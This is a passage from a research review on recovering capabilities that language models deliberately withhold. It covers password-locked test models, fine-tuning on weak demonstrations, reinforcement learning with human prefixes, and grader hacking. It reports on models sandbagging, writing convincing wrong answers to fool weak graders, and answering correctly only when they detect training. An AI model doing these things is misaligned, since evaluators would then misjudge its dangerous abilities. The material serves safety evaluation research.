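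*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, was among the methods that failed there.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer an explanation. They found that a lock added by fine-tuning behaves like a threshold. The score stays at the locked level until one component of the model's internal activity gets close to its value during honest answers, so a push that falls short has no effect. Setting the component directly to that value recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning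 did.

A gate like this could also mislead an evaluator who uses reinforcement learning. The score might stay flat for many steps while training moves the model towards the threshold, and an evaluator who stopped early would report a failure. Le and colleagues did not study how the score changes during reinforcement learning, so this is only a possibility.

Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations is still the baseline that new elicitation methods have to match. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach and tests on password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), some models trained to resist reinforcement learning did resist it, but supervised training on correct examples restored their performance.

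Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on an easily unlocked model is weak evidence that an elicitation method works well. A useful test model should underperform only where its overseer could not find the answer, keep underperforming under elicitation, and still have the knowledge it withholds. They judge that password-locked models meet the first and last of these conditions, but that their underperformance doesn't withstand further training.

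Finke and colleagues' test model looks for security flaws in code and withholds the ones a weaker model would miss. On the hard flaws, the original model found about 71% and the weaker one about 8%. The test model withstood prompting and, in part, further training. Finke and colleagues don't claim it would withstand every method, and they didn't test reinforcement learning from prefixes. Still, success with that method on a model like this would be more convincing than success on an ordinary password-locked one.

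### Objections to artificial test models

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the main objections. Developers designed all of these test models to underperform. A model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it might do so by a different mechanism, so an elicitation method that works on the test models might fail on that model.

Greenblatt and colleagues raise similar doubts about their own models. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour into the model directly, which may have made it easier to elicit than a natural ability. The weak models had also been trained on the task, so the locked models sometimes succeeded. If a real model never succeeded by chance, reinforcement learning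 without a prefix would do worse than it did in these experiments.

Redwood Research replies that a few varied test models can still provide reasonably strong evidence. If training penalises underperformance, the simplest change is for the model to stop deciding to underperform. That should take few examples, as removing refusals does, largely regardless of what originally caused the underperformance. If this is right, elicitation will succeed across very different ways of hiding a capability, which researchers can test on artificial models.

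The evidence so far mostly supports the reply for training on correct demonstrations. This training worked on locks triggered by passwords and by language, on built-in and added locks, and on broad and narrow ones, although the number of demonstrations varied. However, Le and colleagues found that the internal direction controlling the hiding differs depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produced the hiding. The mechanism therefore matters, at least for methods that act on the model's internal activity.

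The reply is less convincing for reinforcement learning, because a training signal can penalise underperformance only if the model sometimes does better. Redwood Research suggests that people could point out a promising strategy and tell the model to pursue it. If the model still did suspiciously badly, a person could write the missing actions and train the model on them. A human prefix also points out a strategy, but in more detail.

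The other main objection is that a test with a locked model shows only whether elicitation reaches a level that researchers can already observe with the password. Some abilities may have no such reference point. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns from experience over a month. Developers could neither train the skills involved directly nor measure them in advance, so nobody could build a locked model with a known level of that ability.

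Using more varied test models can't solve this problem. Results on locked models support claims about abilities similar to those researchers have already measured, and the support weakens as models' abilities go beyond those.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a password-locked model on human prefixes. There is reason to expect this to work, because reinforcement learning unlocked models that already succeeded occasionally, and a prefix can raise the success rate. However, worked examples in the prompt did not unlock the models, so a prefix might not either. The locked model might continue an expert's opening as badly as the weak model would. The prefix would then have to be long enough for even the weak model to finish the solution sometimes.

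A direct test could proceed as follows.

1. Choose tasks that have human-written solutions and a reliable automatic check, such as competition mathematics or capture-the-flag challenges. Set some of the tasks aside for the final test.
2. Lock a capable model so that it almost never succeeds without the password. Measure its score with the password, and keep the password from the team that carries out the elicitation.
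3. Cut the human solutions at several points, and train the locked model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of guided and unguided problems.
4. Give identical copies of the locked model the same amount of computing for plain reinforcement learning, for fine-tuning on the full human solutions, and for reinforcement learning with prefixes taken from unrelated problems.
5. Test every copy without password or prefix, on the training tasks and on the reserved ones.
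6. Test every copy again with the password.

The locked model's success rate has to be low enough that plain reinforcement learning stalls, or the prefixes will have little to add. About 30,000 attempts without a success, such as 100 on each of 300 problems, would show with 95% confidence that the average success rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The test includes unrelated prefixes because almost any training may partly unlock the model. If they work as well as prefixes from the expert's solution, the content of that solution is not what brings out the ability. A model that truly lacks the ability should also go through the same training, as a control.

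The final test with the password would help to separate unlocking an ability from learning a new one. Suppose a model scores 50% with the password and 0% without it before training. If prefix training raises the score without the password to 48% and leaves the score with it at 50%, the training has probably uncovered an existing ability. If both scores rise to 70%, the model has also learned something from the training. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model could learn a new method that happens to bring it to the same 50%.

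The result on the reserved tasks matters most because the model can't have memorised their answers. If prefix training recovered most of the hidden performance on these tasks while plain reinforcement learning stayed near zero, evaluators would have direct evidence that prefix training can uncover a withheld ability. If prefix training failed, they would know that it can miss an ability the model has.

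The experiment should cover several kinds of lock, including a narrow one like Oak's and a more resistant one like Finke and colleagues'. Greenblatt and colleagues used about three hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, for each reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter model. Longer solutions would cost more, but a university group should still be able to afford a first version in mathematics, which would need no dangerous material.

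## Weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning

Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models on tasks where they could check the answers. For some dangerous tasks, evaluators have no reliable way to check answers and no one who can write a correct demonstration. The best available supervisor may be a less capable AI model, which makes mistakes in both its demonstrations and its grading of another model's work. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) asked whether training with such a supervisor can still restore a sandbagging model's full performance.

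The researchers came from Redwood Research, Anthropic, the University of Oxford and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers on cue, and a blue team tried to restore the model's performance. The technology news site The Decoder describes the design and gives the figures in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

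The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and programming problems from Code Contests. The blue team's two supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, were both less capable than gpt-oss-120b. The team also had ten answers it knew to be correct. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare it to resist, which was meant to make the estimates conservative.

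### What each kind of training recovered

The table gives the share of the model's full performance that training recovered.

| Training | Supervision | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning | ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning | a weaker model as grader | nothing on mathematics in nearly all runs |
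| Reinforcement learning | ten verified answers | failed |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | weaker supervisors, including Llama | 88–99% |

The difference is clearest in mathematics with the Llama supervisor, where fine-tuning alone recovered 40%, reinforcement learning alone recovered almost nothing, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88%. With GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuning alone came close to full performance, so reinforcement learning could add little.

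Ten verified answers worked about as well as the two-stage method, so an evaluator who can obtain that many correct solutions may not need a weaker supervisor or reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues likewise unlocked their models with single demonstrations. The two-stage method is most useful when nobody can supply correct solutions.

Recovering 88% may not be enough for a risk decision. If a model can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks and the threshold for extra safeguards is 45%, an evaluator who recovers 88% of its ability measures 44% and places it below the threshold. (These figures are invented.)

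### Why a weak grader rewards convincing errors

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that are all wrong if the grader is reliable, but a weak grader can produce a misleading signal. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the grader accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted solutions have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six have −0.25. Training then strengthens whatever made the two errors convincing. A sandbagging model is well placed to exploit this because it already writes plausible wrong answers.

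Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect in models that weren't sandbagging. If a is the model's accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

acceptance rate = a × T + (1 − a) × F.

Training can raise the acceptance rate by raising either accuracy (a) or the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers (F). Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. F rose from 65% to 91% and the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the grader's overestimate barely changed.

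Because the acceptance rate can't exceed 1, the grader can overestimate accuracy by at most 1 minus the model's true accuracy. That is 20 percentage points for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 90 for one that sandbags down to 10%. Sandbagging therefore creates room for reward hacking. Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by preventing long reasoning, so the effect in that experiment is near the upper end of the range.

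A stronger grader helps only partly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen models against eight graders, in 12 pairings. The grader was at least as large as the model it graded in all but one pairing. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, yet graders accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain.

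One accepted solution contains an ordinary addition error. The task was to find how many pictures three people drew altogether. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A grader almost five times the model's size scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

In Wang's experiments, graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start later accepted fewer errors. The weakest Qwen grader began accepting many more of the small model's wrong answers after about 14 training steps, while the strongest did so after about 49. An evaluator can test a grader in the same way before training, using a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. But 12 pairings of grader and model were too few to establish whether the grader's quality matters more than the gap between them.

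In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with much larger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as grader. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the fall came sooner with an even weaker grader. The researchers could see the fall only because they had the correct answers, so an evaluator without those answers would not know when to stop training.

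### Possible repairs to the grader

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticise its own solutions as well. The grader read each solution together with a critique before deciding. With critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and it held up for much longer. Training with a reward for correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%. However, in early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to hack the grader, winning almost every time by writing at length because the grader favoured longer text.

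Using several graders helped less. After Zhou's training, a panel of three models from different families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the grader commit to its own answer before using the one under review worked far better, cutting the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%. But such a grader can recognise a correct answer only if it has solved the problem itself. If it solves one olympiad problem in ten, it rejects about nine correct answers in ten, and rewards become scarce again.

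A small number of known answers can also stabilize training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded itself eventually lost accuracy while its reward kept rising. Giving the grader the correct answers to 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented this. That model was not deliberately underperforming, so known answers might not work as well on one that is.

In Ryd and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on the ten verified answers alone failed for a different reason. The grader was reliable, but the model hardly ever gave a correct answer. This is exploration hacking, in which a model underperforms so consistently that training has too few good attempts to reinforce. The red team's model answered incorrectly up to 90% of the time, so it was sometimes right. But its correct answers may have come mostly from the easier problems, which would leave no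 correct answers to reward on some of the others.

Ten verified answers are also too few to show when reward hacking has begun. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets at least six of ten questions right about one time in six, so an evaluator could mistake it for one with 60% accuracy. The evaluator would need more verified answers to choose a stopping point with any confidence.

### Why imperfect demonstrations help

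According to Ryd and colleagues, the two-stage method works because fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers stops the stronger model from sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then raises its performance above the weaker model's level.

The weaker model's answers are often wrong, but they are genuine attempts. A model trained to imitate them learns to attempt the problem and keeps most of its own knowledge. Some of its attempts are then correct, and reinforcement learning can reward these. Fine-tuning alone falls short of the model's full capability, as it did with Greenblatt and colleagues' weak demonstrations, because it also teaches the model to copy the weaker model's mistakes.

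It is less obvious why the second stage works with a grader that the model could fool before. Part of the answer is probably that correct attempts change the average signal. Suppose that the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If every answer is wrong, the reward can only favour some errors over others. If 40% of the answers are correct, the average reward is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

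Correct answers then have an average advantage of +0.18 and wrong ones −0.12, so training favours correct answers overall. The acceptance rates are invented. Each update still reinforces the accepted errors, and this calculation doesn't rule out reward hacking later in training.

Fine-tuning may also make the model worse at deception. In one test, the blue team faced a model that had already learned to fool its supervisor. According to The Decoder, fine-tuning weakened that skill enough for reinforcement learning to restore real performance.

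In their experiment with 16 middling answers, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, but they had a reliable reward for the second stage. Ryd and colleagues went further by using weaker models both to write the demonstrations and to grade the results.

Zhou, Wang, and Kenton and colleagues all found reward hacking in models that were not sandbagging, so stopping a model from sandbagging can't fully prevent reward hacking. The second stage may have succeeded because it stopped early enough, because gpt-oss-120b could quickly find correct answers once it tried, or because the graders were good enough for these tasks. All the tasks were short and needed only one step. In a long task, a model has many more chances to fail on purpose, for example by reading the wrong data file, and a weak grader has much more to check.

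The red team's preparation makes the test harder in one respect, but the sandbagging came from narrow fine-tuning, so the usual doubt about artificial test models still applies.

### When the model can tell training from use

Ryd and colleagues stress that their result depends on the model being unable to distinguish training from later use. They tested this by giving the model cues that revealed which one it was in. A model that can tell them apart can answer correctly during training, which leaves the trainer nothing to correct, and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

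With Llama as supervisor, the share of performance recovered by the two-stage method fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. The mathematics figure is slightly below the 40% that fine-tuning alone recovered from a model without the cues. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then brought part of it back. The reward depended only on the model's behavior in training, so nothing discouraged it from sandbagging elsewhere.

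Developers can't assume that current models lack such cues. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic adds that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but acknowledges that its measures of whether models recognise them are imperfect.

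An evaluator is in a better position here than a developer who needs the model to work well after release. If the model solves a dangerous task during training without a prefix, and a reliable check confirms the result, the model has shown the ability even if it fails the final test. Evaluators should save the unguided training rollouts and report their success rate next to the final score. If the grader is weak, a high training score may come only from convincing errors, so someone has to verify the successes.

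Human prefixes make the condition harder to meet. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well only when it suspects it is being trained. One possible cue they mention is text that the model would not have written itself. A guided problem in POPE contains such text, along with an instruction to continue a partial solution. A sandbagging model could solve the guided problems and deliberately fail the unguided ones.

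The unguided half of POPE's training mixture would correct this only if the model sometimes solved the problems in it. If the model always failed, GRPO would get no signal from those problems. The evaluator would see the guided score rise and the unguided score stay flat, which also happens when an honest model comes to depend on the prefix. Gradually shortening the prefix to nothing might help, because there would be no sharp boundary between guided and unguided problems. The evaluator should also keep the system prompt, tools and answer format the same in training and the final test.

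### What this means for human prefixes

The study suggests that human partial solutions may not need to come from experts. Answers from Llama 3.1-8B were enough to stop a far more capable model from sandbagging, even on olympiad mathematics. If a flawed or clumsy human solution also makes a sandbagging model attempt the task, reinforcement learning could then bring out the rest of its ability. The evaluator might therefore use partial solutions from people who understand a dangerous task but can't complete it. Such people are easier to find than experts who can, and their partial solutions are less hazardous to store.

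But Ryd and colleagues used complete demonstrations and trained the model to reproduce them. POPE only places the prefix in the prompt, so the model's weights are unchanged when it writes its first rollouts, and it may sandbag as soon as the prefix ends. No one has tested whether an imperfect prefix works as context.

Prefixes address only one of the two ways reinforcement learning alone failed. They could counter exploration hacking, since a model that starts close enough to the end of a solution may reach a correct answer even with little effort. They don't fix a weak grader. An expert's correct opening could even make a false conclusion look more credible, and training would reward the whole continuation.

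The results of Qu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning should not always come before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on full human solutions left their model far weaker on hard problems than plain reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model made hardly any more of the hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone.

The two studies probably disagree because the models failed for different reasons. Gpt-oss-120b could readily produce the answers it was withholding, so a push towards honest effort was enough. Qu and colleagues' model was already trying, and copying short human solutions disrupted the long reasoning it relied on. Taylor and colleagues raise the same concern about reasoning models that learn from another model's demonstrations. The source of the demonstrations could also matter, because Ryd and colleagues used AI supervisors, whose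 style may be easier for another model to adopt.

An evaluator who sees only failures usually doesn't know which explanation applies, so it makes sense to train separate copies of the model. One copy would get light fine-tuning on imperfect demonstrations and then reinforcement learning, and another would go straight to reinforcement learning with prefixes. A third could combine the two, with fine-tuning to break any sandbagging and prefixes to make success more common. If only the copies with fine-tuning improve, sandbagging is the more likely explanation, although models that aren't sandbagging sometimes improve after a demonstration too.

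An expert's prefix might give the model the solution, so weak demonstrations are better evidence in this respect. If a model trained on Llama's answers goes on to solve problems far beyond Llama's ability, it can't have taken the solutions from Llama. It either had the ability already or acquired it during reinforcement learning.

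## Whether reinforcement learning reveals a capability or teaches it

A score after training describes the trained model, not the one the developer plans to release. When a model succeeds only after training on an expert's prefixes, the developer could object that the evaluator taught it a dangerous skill and then reported that it already had the skill. This objection applies to any reinforcement learning, but it is stronger with human prefixes because they bring an expert's ideas into the training.

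Researchers disagree about whether outcome-reward reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities it lacked. They usually test this by giving the base model (the model before this training) and the trained model the same large number of attempts, then comparing which problems each can solve.

### Evidence that base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised the average success rate on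 the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

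With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 25 right in at least one attempt but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is unlikely to explain them because a guess almost never passes a full set of software tests.

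They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token),

which is lower when the base model finds a text more predictable. They sampled 16 solutions from the trained model on each of two competition problems. The base model found these about as predictable as the most predictable of its own solutions, which suggests that the trained model was choosing among things the base model already tended to write.

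But an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. If the base model gives a decisive token a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy often jumps at one such step, so low perplexity is weak evidence that the base model would have found the solution.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with the same outcome. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved them after reinforcement learning. Even without this training, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, these problems were far easier than those for which an evaluator would need prefixes, since the model already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts on average before this training.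 A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the answer format was marked leniently, which suggests that reasoning improved somewhat.

Training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. They conclude that outside solutions can teach new patterns of reasoning. A human solution could do the same, but a prefix contains only part of one, and POPE does not train the model to reproduce that part.

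### Evidence of new abilities

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this question using puzzles the model can't have seen before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one group, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

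Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model used for POPE, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this group in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was below about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. Training with plain GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but complete solutions remained extremely rare.

After the switch back to an all-or-nothing reward, the model completely solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly to almost 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole test set, though nobody had shown it a solution.

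Partial credit may therefore be an alternative to human prefixes where a program can check intermediate progress. In a simulated intrusion, for example, the evaluator could reward the model for each machine it reaches. The evaluator would have to define progress but wouldn't have to supply a solution, so a later success would be harder to attribute to ideas copied from an expert.

The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve a kind of problem it previously could not. It is weaker evidence of a broad new ability, because the same strategy can work on puzzles that differ only in their colour sequence. In their wider experiments, Sun and colleagues found that training transferred well to harder versions of familiar problems and to new combinations of skills, but poorly to problems that required an unfamiliar idea.

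Ordinary reinforcement learning has produced smaller gains. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) takes mathematics problems that a base model fails and measures the share that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share. The paper suggests that they may improve little mainly because they fail to find successful lines of reasoning, rather than because they cannot learn them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument about problems on which a model never earns a reward.

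Differences in training method partly reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues studied methods that learn only from successes the model finds by itself. Partial credit and human prefixes provide a learning signal even when the model never succeeds on its own. The finding that ordinary training mostly reveals existing abilities therefore doesn't carry over to training on human prefixes, which is more likely to teach new ones.

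### Agents that search for information

Mathematics problems require only text, whereas an agent can also gather information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that a test of an agent should vary both the number of attempts, k, and the number of steps allowed in each attempt, T. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each has at most T rounds of interaction. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded under that limit, the estimate is

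PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in 64 attempts, it is 1.6% for k = 1, 50% for k = 32 and 100% for k = 64.

The second number matters because some tasks have steps that depend on earlier results. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may first have to search for the director's name. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts don't let it use that name in a second search.

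Zhai and colleagues define three terms for a fixed T:

- The capability boundary is the set of problems that a model can solve at least once, given unlimited attempts.
- Capability expansion occurs when the trained model's boundary includes a problem outside the base model's.
- Efficiency improvement occurs when both models can solve a problem, but the trained model succeeds more often in a single attempt.

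The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 mathematics problems without tools and on 200 research questions, for which it could search a small set of paragraphs. Half of the research questions compared two things, so the model could plan both searches from the question. The other half were "bridge" questions, in which the result of one search should determine the next. The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO on 200 separate research questions and fine-tuned another on worked searches for the same 200. The table shows how many of the 100 problems of each type each model solved within 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt for the research questions.

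| Problems | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the base model scored slightly higher with a single attempt (36.3% versus 33.5%), but the reinforcement learning model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities on tasks with dependent steps.

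Too few questions changed to support that conclusion firmly. If a gain and a loss were equally likely for each of the six bridge questions that changed, reinforcement learning would do at least this well about 11% of the time. The paper's 95% intervals overlap, at 2 to 8 questions gained and 1 to 5 lost. They also understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats a question with no successes in 64 attempts as having a success rate of exactly zero. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning is stronger, because the reinforcement learning model solved nine of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved.

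Other results in the paper suggest that changes in behaviour account for some of the gains. With no searches allowed, the base model answered 6 of the 100 comparison questions within 64 attempts, the reinforcement learning model 24 and the fine-tuned model 67. The questions were new to all three models. Many comparison questions have only two plausible answers, so the trained models probably guessed more readily when they couldn't search.

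Raising the step limit sometimes lowered the base model's score. The model solved 84 comparison questions when it could search once and 82 when it could search five times, and its single-attempt success rate fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues prove that a higher limit can't lower the score, but the proof assumes that the model behaves the same way under every limit. With one search, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved only one more comparison question than the base model, compared with four more in the table. An evaluator should therefore try several step limits before concluding that the base model can't do a task.

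The researchers' account of the mechanism is also in some tension with their references to new capabilities. They found that reinforcement learning increased the probability of useful strategies the base model already had, without adding many new ones. On the five bridge questions that only the reinforcement learning model solved, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but used it badly. The trained model started with nearly the same search, but then copied the relevant name directly into the next step. That could be a new ability or a more reliable use of an old one, and 64 attempts per question are too few to tell which.

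### What a finite number of attempts can't show

The capability boundary is defined for unlimited attempts, but the experiment used 64. If the base model fails a problem 64 times, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

More attempts lower that limit but never bring it to zero. A language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle write any solution that fits within its maximum output length. (Some sampling settings can make a particular text impossible by excluding the least likely tokens.) Taken literally, the definition puts nearly every problem with a written answer inside the base model's boundary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts.

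Researchers often select problems that the base model failed on every attempt, but some of those failures are due to bad luck. For example, the untrained model could already solve some of Qu and colleagues' hard problems. An expansion rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base model's result on a fresh set of attempts.

### Four regimes

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) focus on the behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget, which they call its accessible support, rather than everything it could ever produce. They say training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

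They start from reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If p₀(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing response y to problem x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model satisfies

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β).

The objective behind this formula resembles free energy in physics, which balances energy against entropy. Supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with example answers in place of the reward.

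If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, β = 0.2 raises the success rate to 1.5%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 69%. A modest change in one setting can make rare successes common, so a sudden rise in the score doesn't prove that the model has a new ability.

However, the formula describes only the best possible result, which training can't reach if it never samples a success. Qu and colleagues also trained without this penalty by default. As β approaches zero, the formula makes any possible success nearly certain, so it is little help in predicting what a real training run without the penalty will achieve.

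Li and Liu distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | Before training | What improvement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model readily produces the behaviour | Examples or rewards that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but appears in repeated attempts | A way to select the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools or feedback that help attempts get through the chain |
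| Unsupported | The model does not produce the behaviour | New information or a different learning process |

They don't discuss prefixes, but the regimes help distinguish kinds of prefix. Prefixes taken from the model's own successes, as in PrefixRL, fall under tail reweighting because the model has already solved the task without help.

Training from a short human prefix is mostly barrier-crossing discovery, because the prefix takes the model past an unlikely beginning and the model must still find the rest. But the content of the prefix matters more than its length. A single line naming a software flaw the model doesn't know about supplies new information, and the task was unsupported without it.

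There is some evidence that the model absorbs such content. In the POPE experiments, the trained model's unguided solution to the inequality problem treated λ as a largest possible value and explored extreme cases, as the prefix had. Qu and colleagues also expect prefixes to have a limit. They write that a model that lacks the knowledge a problem requires may have to train on material from the solution itself.

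The developer's objection is most convincing when the human solution is nearly complete. The model then only has to write the ending, which it may already be able to do. In that case the reward reinforces familiar behaviour, and the expert supplies the difficult part. If the model later solves the whole task by itself, it may well have learned that part from the expert's text.

The scheme doesn't classify withheld abilities well. Whether a password-locked model's ability lies within its accessible support depends on which prompts the evaluator tries. Training that unlocks the model looks the same as training that creates a new ability to an evaluator who doesn't have the password.

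### Why the answer depends on the question

If a developer plans to release a model's weights, or someone might steal them, whether training reveals an ability or teaches it matters less than how much the training costs. Attackers can do the training themselves, so an ability that is cheap to teach is a risk. Zhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning run took about 55 hours on a single GPU. Training a much larger model on long intrusions would cost far more, and the risk depends on whether a serious attacker could afford it.

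The evaluator must also consider where an attacker would get the prefixes. Someone who already has a complete expert solution to a task gains little from training a model to solve it. The training becomes dangerous when it also helps with tasks for which the attacker has no solution, or when public solutions provide all the prefixes it requires. A report on an open-weight model should therefore state how much computing and expert time was needed to reach the score, and how far the improvement extends beyond the training tasks.

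When a model may be withholding an ability, only what it could do before the evaluation counts, because the worry is that it could use the ability after release without further training. If the training taught the ability, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model had been sandbagging, and then distrust its other test results. It is more dangerous to dismiss a hidden ability as something the training taught, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

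### Tests that separate revealing from teaching

Before any training, the evaluator should sample the base model heavily. A reasonable minimum is the number of unguided rollouts that training will later use on the same task, since the base model might have found a success within that many attempts. The evaluator should vary the prompts and step limits and read any successes to rule out lucky guesses. One sound success shows that the ability was already there. If all of 10,000 attempts fail, the success rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 30% after training is at least a thousandfold increase. This shows how hard the ability was to reach, but not whether training taught it, because a model that is withholding the ability can also fail 10,000 times.

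Next, the evaluator can shorten the prefix until the gain disappears. Each prefix length requires a separate copy of the original model, because a single model trained on progressively shorter prefixes might already have learned the missing content from the longer ones. Suppose an expert's prefix for a simulated intrusion first maps the network and then identifies a vulnerable server. If training on the map alone still leads to unguided success, the model must have found the server by itself. If removing the line about the server eliminates the gain, that line may have taught the model what it lacked.

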